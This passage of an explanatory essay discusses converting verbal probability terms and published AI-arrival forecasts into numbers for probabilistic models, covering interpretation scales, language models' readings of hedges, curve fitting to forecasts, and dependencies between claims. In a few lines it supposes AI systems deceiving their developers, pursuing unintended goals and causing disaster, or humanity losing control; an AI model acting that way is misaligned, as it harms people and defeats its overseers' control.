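An encoder can borrow an existing scale, but official scales disagree. "Likely" means more than 66 per cent on the IPCC's scale, 63 to 87 per cent on Kent's chart, and 55 to 80 per cent in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), which sets standards for American intelligence analysis. A 58 per cent chance is therefore "likely" only under the directive, and a 95 per cent chance only under the IPCC's scale. An encoder who applies any of these scales to an author who never adopted it is still guessing what the author meant.

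Researchers can also build a scale from how people use the words. Budescu reports that he and others fitted new boundaries to American readers' everyday understanding of the four terms above, then tested those boundaries on Australian and British readers. About 40 per cent of the readings matched the new boundaries, compared with 26 per cent for the official ones. Some of that gain probably comes from wider bands for "very likely" and "very unlikely", which include more answers.

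A distribution keeps more of the disagreement than a band does. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to read sentences in which an invented speaker believes it is, for example, "likely" that her boss has two pets. The participants estimated the speaker's probability in steps of five points. Each of 14 phrases received 188 answers, and an encoder could enter all the answers for a phrase as a distribution instead of a single number. The answers varied considerably. Someone who always gave the most common answer would match a randomly chosen person only 28 per cent of the time, and the average participant would do so 18 per cent of the time.

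*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its values from a meta-analysis that gives the mean reading of each of 35 expressions, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. These intervals show how precisely researchers know the average, not how much individual readers differ, so an encoder who used one as the range of a word's meaning would make the range too narrow.

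All of these methods estimate what people in general mean by a word, but a faithful probabilistic model should reflect what one author meant. *IDEA* (2026), a method for making language models' decisions easier to inspect, estimates the number each word stands for from a language model's own answers. It collects the model's verbal answers to many variations of a question, then alternates between estimating the probability behind each answer and revising the value of each word, while keeping "likely" above "unlikely". A single essay rarely has enough hedged sentences to estimate its author's values this way.

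A sentence that gives both a word and a number is often the best evidence of what its author means by the word. Carlsmith described the feasibility of powerful AI agents as "more likely than not" in his later summary, and he had earlier given a similar claim 65 per cent. This suggests roughly how he uses the phrase, although he may have changed his mind in between. Budescu and colleagues found that each person interpreted such words fairly consistently from one sentence to the next, so a clue like this may apply to the rest of a text.

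### How context shifts a word

The probability people assign to a word such as "likely" depends on the event it describes. People take the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. Once researchers control for how common the events are, people also give higher numbers when the consequences are severe. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of research on how people and language models express doubt, cites work from the 1980s for the first effect and several later experiments for the second.

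A takeover by AI systems would be both unprecedented and extremely severe, so the two effects work against each other, and it is hard to know which one influences a reader of Carlsmith more. An encoder can at least avoid assuming that "likely" means the same thing in "chips will likely get cheaper" and "humanity will likely lose control".

On average, readers don't treat "likely" and "unlikely" as exact opposites. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses a benchmark that pools 20 studies of human readers, in which the average readings of the two words add up to 85% instead of 100%. Suppose an author writes that a model is "unlikely to be aligned" and the encoder, who needs a variable for misalignment, rewords this as "likely to be misaligned". With the average readings, the rewording lowers the probability of misalignment by 15 percentage points. It is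 safer to convert the author's own phrase to a number and then subtract that from 100%.

Readers from different countries also interpret probability words differently. *Lost in translation?* compared the Chinese and British public and found that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's definitions and varied more from person to person.

Readers may not treat a sentence with no hedge as certain, so an encoder who assigns it a probability of 1 may overstate the confidence it conveys. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes examples of whole sentences that five people each rated from 0 to 100. An unhedged statement that two people first met in South Carolina received ratings from 70 to 85, while a sentence that began "I'm positive" received 85 to 95.

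### Words that give no odds

"May", "might", "could" and "possible" often do not express a probability. Kent wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. He knew that people also used it for odds below about 40 per cent.

Later research supports him. Petridis and colleagues note that some readers take "possible" to mean a chance near zero, while others take it to mean one near 50 per cent. The average in their benchmark is about 37 per cent, which describes neither group well. An encoder who took 0.37 from a table of averages would be using a number that few readers, and perhaps no author, had in mind.

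"Could" can also report only a capability, as in Kent's example that the Soviets "could develop" a certain radar. Writers on AI use the word this way when they say that a model could deceive its developers, which leaves open how often the model would do so.

Probability also differs from confidence in the evidence. A person can be 50 per cent sure of heads because she has tossed the coin a thousand times, or 50 per cent sure that a company will release a model this year because she knows nothing about its plans. Kent's example is a briefing officer who says that a foreign government will "probably" extend a runway, despite having almost no evidence of its intentions. When an author writes that the evidence is thin, the encoder should usually widen the range without moving its centre. Budescu and colleagues recommend that the IPCC do something similar, for example by writing "likely (66%–85%)"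 for one claim and "likely (80%–90%)" for another that it understands better.

Kent also considers the phrase "we believe it likely". In his scheme, "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 per cent, and multiplying them would give 56 per cent. He calls this multiplication ridiculous, because the writer only wants to sound less blunt and almost never means to change the odds. His rule was to take the number from "likely" and ignore "we believe". This is a good rule for encoders, except when "we believe" is the only sign of doubt in a sentence.

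The encoder should leave a value blank in these cases:

- The author says only that something may or could happen.
- The author says that nobody can estimate the probability.
- The author reports someone else's claim without judging it.
- The author gives a probability only under conditions that the model doesn't include.

Replacing a blank with 0.5 would attribute to the author a definite opinion they never expressed. The model can still calculate a range with the blank left in. If an argument has two steps at 0.7 and a third that is merely "possible", the product lies between 0 and 0.49. That range is wide, but narrowing it would require asking the author or another expert.

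### Three claims called "likely"

Here is another short invented argument:

> By 2040, developers will likely build AI agents that can run a company. If they do, some of these agents will likely pursue goals that nobody intended. If that happens, at least one will likely cause a major disaster.

Each claim after the first assumes the earlier ones, so the encoder can multiply the three probabilities. Suppose the encoder considers 0.6, 0.7 and 0.85 as values for "likely". Budescu illustrates a default meaning for the word with the range 0.6 to 0.85, and 0.7 is close to the median in the Illinois experiment.

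| Value given to "likely" | Calculation | Probability that all three claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 | 0.34 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 | 0.61 |

The highest result is nearly three times the lowest, and the disaster goes from probably not happening to probably happening, even though every step used the author's own word. The gap would grow with more steps, so long chains of verbal claims are especially sensitive to the choice of numbers.

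An encoder might represent the uncertainty by simulation, drawing a value for "likely" at random each time the word appears. This makes the result look more certain than it is, because one author probably uses the word in much the same way throughout, while separate draws often let a high value for one claim offset a low value for another. If the three values are equally probable, separate draws give 0.6 for all three claims in only one run in 27. Drawing a single value per run and using it for all three claims does so in a third of runs, and the standard deviation of the product rises from 0.09 to 0.17.

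### How language models read the words

Programs that encode texts automatically rely on language models, so it matters whether the models assign these words the same probabilities as people do. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions stands for, with ten repetitions. Together, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and almost always placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" correctly. But they gave higher numbers than people did for most of the other expressions. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 per cent for the models and 37 per cent for people. The gap seemed slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the evidence for that was weak.

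They also tested whether the models were consistent. They gave a model a number, asked it for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word stands for. The second number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. A model that always answered 50 would be off by an average of 25, and four small models did worse. Asking models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent but didn't remove the upward shift, and it led a few to misread the task altogether.

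*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) likewise found that models rank words such as "likely" in the same order but assign them different numbers. Two encoding programs built on different models could therefore give the same essay different probabilities even if both represent its argument correctly. Printing the table a program uses to convert words to numbers, or supplying one, would make this source of disagreement visible.

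These tests presented the words with little or no surrounding text, but in an encoder's source text they are attached to claims that a model may rate as implausible. Belem and colleagues tested ten models on words attached to claims in 2024, and seven matched the most common human answers better than individual people did on average. But when a speaker called a statement "likely", the models tended to give a lower estimate of the speaker's confidence if the statement was false than if it was true. The average difference across the six best models and all the phrases was 7 points, far more than for people. A model with this bias would understate an author's confidence in an argument about AI risk if it rated the argument as implausible. Petridis and colleagues tested mostly newer models but didn't check for this bias, so it is unclear how much of it remains.

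The values people give to hedges may not suit hedges written by a model. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the average values people gave to 115 expressions and used them to predict, from the hedges in a model's answers, which answers were correct. The predictions were better than chance in seven of eight tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems. They were also often less accurate than those of other methods. An encoding program should therefore convert the hedges in the original sentence to numbers, because converting those in its own summary risks losing the author's meaning.

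### The false-precision objection

Many people object to turning words into numbers at all. Kent called his opponents the "poets", and one of them accused him of giving language a "bogus precision". Budescu observes that most people avoid exact figures partly for this reason. The objection is especially strong for advanced AI, where there are no past cases to count. A number can also misrepresent the author. She may write "likely" with no exact probability in mind, in which case an encoder who enters 0.72 attributes to her an opinion she doesn't hold.

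Ranges partly address this, because an encoder who reports 0.22 to 0.61 for the argument about AI agents does not have to settle on one meaning of "likely". Sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result while changing the inputs, shows whether the vagueness matters. Raising the first claim's probability from 0.6 to 0.85, with the others held at 0.7, increases the result from 0.29 to 0.42. Someone who would act on any risk above 10 per cent can ignore the ambiguity, because every reading gives a higher risk than that, but someone who would act only above 50 per cent has to find out what the author meant. Without numbers, neither could tell whether "likely" was clear enough for their purpose.

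Somebody still has to choose the ends of a range, however. Starting "likely" at 0.55, as the American directive does, would lower the bottom of the resulting range from 0.22 to 0.17. No range for "likely" can settle what the author meant by "a major disaster". Budescu and colleagues make this point about a forecast of a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation. Readers may disagree about the probability term or about which changes count as large and abrupt, and the numbers alone don't show the source of the disagreement.

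People also tend to copy numbers without the warnings that came with them. Kent describes analysts who had hardly any evidence for the tables they had to produce on a foreign stockpile of nuclear material. They feared that someone would separate the tables from the cautionary text, so they had a warning printed across the figures in red. An encoder can take a similar precaution by storing the author's exact phrase with every number derived from it, so that the word "likely" stays with the 0.7.

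## From published timelines to probability distributions

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive often contain numbers, so the encoder doesn't have to guess what "likely" means. But most authors give only one or two points, such as a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028. A model with a variable for the arrival date needs a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives the chance that advanced AI has arrived by the end of each year. Two points don't determine that curve, and some published dates don't express probabilities.

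### Forecasts, targets, trends and scenarios

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a chance of about 60 per cent that AI systems will be able to do AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 (Clark 2026, *Automating AI Research*). This is his own belief about a future event, so an encoder can use it directly.

A company's target can look much the same. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), gives March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. Companies set targets for many reasons, including to motivate staff and impress investors, so the encoder has no basis for treating March 2028 as the date by which OpenAI thinks success is 50 per cent likely. The target is still evidence. Clark cites OpenAI's earlier aim of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 as one reason to expect progress. (OpenAI reported that month that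 it had got there, by its own measurements.)

Extrapolating a trend also produces a date. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when what it calls an Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest method in the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, estimates that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would provide an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers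 roughly a lower bound, gives spring 2030.

Neither date is a person's forecast unless that person endorses it. Brendan Halstead, another author, got a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the group's full model, and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80. An encoder who wants Halstead's opinion needs the adjusted figures. Similarly, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, the default settings of a model by the research institute Epoch AI give a median of 2036 for transformative AI, but they extrapolate past trends and don't represent the overall view of Epoch's staff.

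A scenario is a detailed story about one way things could go. Kokotajlo was the lead author of the best-known one, *AI 2027* (2025), and Eli Lifland was a co-author. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail, and that a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even if it is unlikely. The overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030. The authors therefore did not share a median of 2027, and the whole story is much less likely to come true than any one event in it.

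The AI Futures Project now measures events against *AI 2027* and estimates that they are moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At 75 per cent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028.

Some forecasts also depend on an easily missed condition. In the same update, the group announced that its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown from, for example, government intervention. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, although some of the authors were explicitly assuming none. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An encoder who plots the group's forecasts over time can't be sure that they all make the same assumption about slowdowns.

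In a Bayesian network, the condition becomes a parent of the arrival date. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that nothing slows AI down, and a 20 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 if something does. Combining these assumed figures with Halstead's 60 per cent for the case where nothing slows AI down gives a marginal probability of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. Forecasters can also supply several conditional figures at once. For *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), the AI evaluation group METR asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) what they would expect given several hypothetical results. Such answers can go straight into a conditional probability table.

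### What has to happen by the date

Two forecasts may give the same date for quite different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses one of the more demanding definitions of AGI. A few years earlier, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which forecasters debated long-term risks. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the tournament's closing survey defined transformative AI by economic growth alone. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, defines "weakly general AI" by a fixed list of tests.

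| Event | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding |
| AI research with no human involvement (Clark) | A frontier model can train its own successor |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One system passes a fixed list of tests |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | A commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour |
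| Transformative AI (tournament survey) | The world's output in some year is more than 15% above the highest in any earlier year |

An AI could satisfy the first row while lawyers and accountants still outperformed it, and the last row could remain false for decades after all the others came true. These differences affect the forecast dates. Hadshar records that in October 2022 the Metaculus medians were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for a stronger version. In July 2026 Metaculus showed August 2028 and October 2032. An encoder who had merged the two questions would have missed that the first forecast hardly moved while the second came forward by about eight years.

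Authors may also use the same label to mean different things. In its charts, the AI Futures Project uses "AGI" for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than the 90th percentile. Definitions can also differ within a single page. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, while the main text gives the definition in the table. Clark first writes of a system that "could plausibly" build its own successor and later of one that is able to. He also expects that a smaller model might train its successor within a year or two, before a frontier model can. As with Carlsmith's premises, it is safest to copy the wording nearest the number.

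### An 80 per cent chance and a median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel two questions about AGI in April and May 2026. The first was how likely it is that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80 per cent. The second was when this would happen, assuming that it does. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

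The institute's heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", without the condition. Anyone who read only the heading would probably enter a 50 per cent chance by 2050. The full answer implies 40 per cent (0.80 × 0.50).

| Date | Probability, assuming it happens before 2100 | Probability without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
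| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional probability reaches 50 per cent after 2050, once the conditional probability is 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5 per cent. That is halfway between the second and third rows, so around 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies an unconditional probability of about 40 per cent by that year.

The multiplication would be exact for one person, but here each figure is the median of a panel, and different people may be in the middle for each question. Here are three invented panelists:

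| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives 0.40, twice the true median in the last column. If the people most confident of AGI this century also expected it soonest, the products would be 0.95 × 0.80, 0.80 × 0.50 and 0.40 × 0.20, and their median would be 0.40. Real panelists are probably closer to this pattern, so 40 per cent is a reasonable estimate, but confirming it would require their individual answers.

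Panel medians also leave out much of the disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the same panel's earlier forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. The years 2039 and 2065 show roughly how unsure a typical expert is, so a curve for the whole panel would have to be wider. How much wider depends on how the encoder pools the experts' forecasts.

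The event is also slightly odd because it requires panelists to agree. They could recognise AGI years after it arrives, or never agree about a system that meets the definition. An earlier question asked the panel what share of panelists would choose each of the slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for 2030. Readers pointed out that this share is different from the scenario's probability, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the summary of another of the panel's surveys, so encoders should work from the full report where they can.

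### Fitting a curve to Clark's two numbers

Besides his 60 per cent for the end of 2028, Clark gave 30 per cent for 2027. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reported this as "30 percent by 2027". To find what the two figures imply for the end of 2030, an encoder has to choose a family of curves. A common choice for waiting times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. It rules out arrival in the past and has a long tail of late dates, much like the skewed distribution that the AI Futures Project gives for its own milestone. The formula is

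P(arrival within *t* years) = Φ((ln *t* − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, μ sets the centre and σ the width. Clark published on 4 May 2026, so the end of 2027 was 1.66 years away and the end of 2028 was 2.66. On a standard bell curve, 30 per cent lies 0.524 standard deviations below the middle and 60 per cent lies 0.253 above it. That gives two equations:

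ln 1.66 = μ − 0.524σ

ln 2.66 = μ + 0.253σ

Subtracting the first from the second gives σ = 0.606, and then μ = 0.825. The median wait is e^0.825, or 2.28 years, which ends in August 2028. The end of 2030 is 4.66 years away, and the formula gives an 88 per cent probability that the wait ends by then.

This assumes that "by 2027" means by the end of that year. If it meant the start, the first point would be 0.66 years away, the curve would be about three times as wide, and the chance by the end of 2030 would drop to 71 per cent. Clark wrote that he didn't expect the event in 2026, and then, "If you had to push me for a 2027 probability, I'd say 30%." This largely rules out the start-of-year reading, which would put that entire 30 per cent in the last eight months of 2026. But his sentence could also mean a 30 per cent chance of arrival during 2027 itself, a possibility the press paraphrase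 removed.

| Reading of the 30 per cent | By end of 2026 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 2% | 30% | 88% |
| During 2027 only | 5% | 35% | 84% |
| By the start of 2027 | 30% | 50% | 71% |

The first two readings both fit the essay and differ by only four points. The value chosen for Clark's other figure matters about as much. He wrote "60%+" at the start of the essay and "~60%" at the end, and using 65 per cent with the first reading raises the result from 88 to 93.

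A curve with two adjustable parameters can fit any two increasing points exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the shape is right. The Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, fits Clark's figures just as well and gives 94 per cent by the end of 2030. That six-point difference comes entirely from the encoder's choice of curve. The forecasts used as inputs may also be unstable. One forecaster, commenting on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking their numbers, they found that they were close to Lifland's and added that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

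### Leaving room for "never"

Using a lognormal curve means assuming that the event will eventually happen, because the curve rises towards 100 per cent. This assumption fits Clark's forecast poorly after 2028. The fitted curve gives a probability of 60 per cent by the end of 2028 and 88 per cent by the end of 2030. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, the curve therefore implies a 70 per cent chance that it will happen in the next two years. But Clark wrote that in this case he would conclude that the current technological approach has a "fundamental deficiency" and that progress would need human invention. It seems unlikely that he would also expect the problem to be solved by the end of 2030.

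The usual fix is to set aside some probability for "never" and fit the curve to the rest. If "never" gets 20 per cent, the curve covers the other 80 per cent, so it has to pass through 0.30 / 0.80 = 37.5 per cent and 0.60 / 0.80 = 75 per cent. The encoder then multiplies the curve's values by 0.80.

| Never share | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 88% | nearly 100% |
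| 10% | 60% | 83% | 90% |
| 20% | 60% | 77% | 80% |
| 30% | 60% | 70% | 70% |

Every row matches both of Clark's numbers. He gave no figure for "never", so the encoder has to choose a row, and the model should record that choice as the encoder's. The choice hardly matters for decisions about the next two years, but a model's results for 2040 will mostly reflect the encoder's assumption.

Some surveys let respondents answer "never", though readers may not see those answers. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 respondents for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year, and two did so for 10 per cent, seven for 50 per cent and 28 for 90 per cent. Those who ticked "never"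 for 90 per cent saw a more than 10 per cent chance that such machines will never exist, but didn't necessarily think them impossible.

Müller and Bostrom left these ticks out of their averages. Their well-known median of 2075 for a 90 per cent chance covers only the 142 people who named a year. Counting the other 28 as later than any named year would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the named years, which is 2075 or later. Some people named years many centuries away, so for a 50 per cent chance the mean was 2081 while the median was 2040. Respondents also had to assume no major disruption to science, so all these figures are conditional on that. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that this survey collected probability distributions but analysed them only with descriptive statistics.

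Offering "never" as an option doesn't help much if the other options are too coarse. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked fellows of an AI society whether superintelligence would arrive in the next 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in more than 25 years, or never. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that the results are hard to compare with Müller and Bostrom's. An encoder could take the share of people who answered "never" from such a survey, but couldn't distinguish a forecast of 2045 from one of 2300, because both fall under "more than 25 years".

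### Epoch AI's comparison of ten forecasts

Epoch AI did this kind of fitting in a review of five models and five judgement-based forecasts, mostly from 2022 or earlier. Where a source didn't give a probability for 2030, 2050 or 2100, the reviewers fitted a gamma distribution, another skewed curve with two parameters, to the points it did give. Eight staff members then weighted each source by how much they trusted it, and the reviewers averaged these weights.

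| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (computing power needed, judged from nature) | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors (chance of success after decades of failure) | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions (past jumps in economic growth) | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights (discoveries still needed) | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
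| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| **Models combined** | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |
| Samotsvety (a team of forecasters) | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Ajeya Cotra's personal forecast | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky's forecast | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
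| **Judgements combined** | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

The reviewers took a weighted average of the models' probabilities, treating each weight as the chance that the model's assumptions are right. They combined the forecasters' judgements using a geometric mean of odds, because each forecaster had already taken everything into account.

Staff members disagreed a lot about the weights. One gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83 and another gave 0.14. The first person's weights, applied to the model rows in the table, imply about a 41 per cent chance by 2050, and the second person's imply about 16 per cent. The review warns that the choice of averaging method can matter even more.

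Fitting curves to the published forecasts changed some of them. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had written that he saw a more than 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch fitted its curve to the last two points and ignored the first, and the result gives 24 per cent by 2030. The curve's figure for 2036 is well above that, which doesn't strictly contradict "more than 10 per cent", but few people would describe it that way. A rise of only 17 points between 2060 and 2100 requires a very wide curve, which also puts a lot of probability in the near future. A lognormal curve measured from 2021 has the same problem, giving 28 per cent by 2036. Adding a 30 per cent chance that transformative AI never arrives lowers that to 12 per cent and still matches both later figures. Karnofsky's summary includes no such chance,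 but a model that has one comes closer to all three of his numbers. Epoch's reviewers acknowledge that they expect their curve to miss important parts of what he believes.

Samotsvety's forecast changed less. Hadshar gives the team's own combined figures from January 2023 as 31, 63 and 81 per cent for the three dates. Epoch, which fitted a curve to each member's forecast before combining them, got 28, 60 and 89 per cent. The largest difference is again for 2100, with the chance of no such system by then at 19 per cent in the team's figures and 11 per cent in Epoch's.

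The review acknowledges that its sources don't all forecast the same event. The whole brain emulation row estimates when somebody could simulate a human brain, which transformative AI doesn't require. The sources also aren't independent. Cotra built the biological anchors model and used an updated version of it for her personal forecast, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the upper half of the table. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the review was titled *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence*, a commenter wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were.

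### Forecasters' inputs in Cotra's model

Cotra's model has two main parts. The first is a probability distribution for the amount of computation needed to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020, based on comparisons with the human brain, a human lifetime and evolution. The second estimates when that much computation will be affordable, based on hardware prices, companies' willingness to spend, and improvements in algorithms. The tournament's superforecasters had answered questions about quantities close to the second part's inputs, so Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put their median answers into the model.

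| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for computing prices to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Spending made the most difference. At a constant rate from 2024 to 2050, doubling every 2.5 years multiplies it about 1,350 times, and doubling every 8.4 years multiplies it about 9 times. (Cotra's growth slows as spending approaches 1 per cent of GDP, so the real gap in her model is smaller.)

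None of the tournament's questions matched Cotra's inputs exactly. For instance, the superforecasters gave prices for 2024 and 2050, and the analysis calculated a halving time from those two points and applied it until 2100. For algorithms, the superforecasters predicted only progress in classifying images. They forecast nothing about the first part of the model, so the analysis kept Cotra's version of it. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Hadshar's follow-up, calls that part a very important driver of the results.

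The superforecasters had also answered several questions about timelines directly, so their own answers can go beside the model's:

| Source | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model with her inputs | 8% | 46% | | 78% |
| Cotra's model with superforecasters' inputs | 3% | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Direct: the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% | 21% | | 75% |
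| Direct: cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the economy as much | | | 13% | |
| Direct: world output grows by more than 15% in a year | | | 3.75% | 3% |

Hadshar emphasises the ninefold gap between the model's 35 per cent for transformative AI by 2070 and the 3.75 per cent that superforecasters gave when asked directly. Much of the gap may come from different definitions. Cotra defines transformative AI as software with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's, and her model only calculates when the computation would be affordable. The superforecasters were asked about growth above 15 per cent in a single year. On the question about Bostrom, their direct answers were close to the model's estimate for 2050 and higher than its estimate for 2100.

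In the last row, the direct answers give a higher chance of very fast growth by 2070 than by 2100, which is impossible for one consistent forecaster. Experts' answers were even less consistent, at 16 per cent for 2070 and 10 per cent for 2100. These are group medians, so they don't prove that any individual was inconsistent, but anyone encoding both figures would get a cumulative curve that falls.

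By July 2023, Epoch's estimates of current hardware prices and of the largest training run already showed that the superforecasters' medians for 2024, which the model used as inputs, were wrong. Cotra's forecast of hardware prices was also wrong, but by less. Correcting such errors would make the model more accurate, but its inputs would no longer be the superforecasters' own.

Cotra was cautious about reading her model's output as a timeline. She expected its probabilities to be too high for the next few years, because data, testing or regulation could hold developers back even when they could afford the computation. She expected them to be too low for the distant future, because people would probably have found another route by then. She was willing to use them as rough estimates for about 10 to 50 years ahead. Hadshar warns against reading the 35 per cent as the view of the tournament's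 forecasters, because they would probably have rejected some of the model's assumptions altogether.

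## Keeping the dependencies between claims

An encoder can copy every probability correctly and still get the wrong total, because the total also depends on how the claims are related. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model, for instance, the medians didn't show whether the forecasters who expected high spending also expected cheap computing. Prose usually omits this kind of information too.

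### Three kinds of dependence

Suppose someone writes, "Developers will probably rush their safety tests, and there will probably be a serious accident." She may mean that an accident is probable if developers rush. If so, the second probability is conditional on the first claim, and the network needs an arrow from rushing to accidents.

She may instead think that competition causes both rushed tests and accidents, because it makes developers hurry and makes customers hand important work to new systems too early. The two would then tend to occur together even if better testing prevented no accidents. In this case the encoder should add a variable for competition, with an arrow to each claim.

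Claims can also be correlated in the author's beliefs even when neither affects the other. How soon advanced AI arrives, for example, has no obvious effect on how hard it is to align, but an author who learns that the pessimists were right about timing has some reason to trust them about alignment too.

A Bayesian network represents both a common cause, such as competition, and a shared worldview, such as pessimism, as an extra parent of several claims, but the two have different uses. If a government reduced competition, the model should lower the probability of both rushed tests and accidents, whereas no policy can change whether the pessimists are right. A reader who disagrees with the author can keep the variable for competition but would have to replace the one for the author's worldview.

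### What separate probabilities leave open

Suppose a text gives one claim a probability of 0.65 and another 0.40, and says nothing about how they are related. In 100 equally likely futures, the first claim is true in 65 and the second in 40. That makes 105, so they must overlap in at least five futures. They can overlap in at most 40, when the second claim is true only in futures where the first is. The general rule, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, is

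max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

| What the encoder knows about the two claims | Probability that both are true |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.05 to 0.40 |
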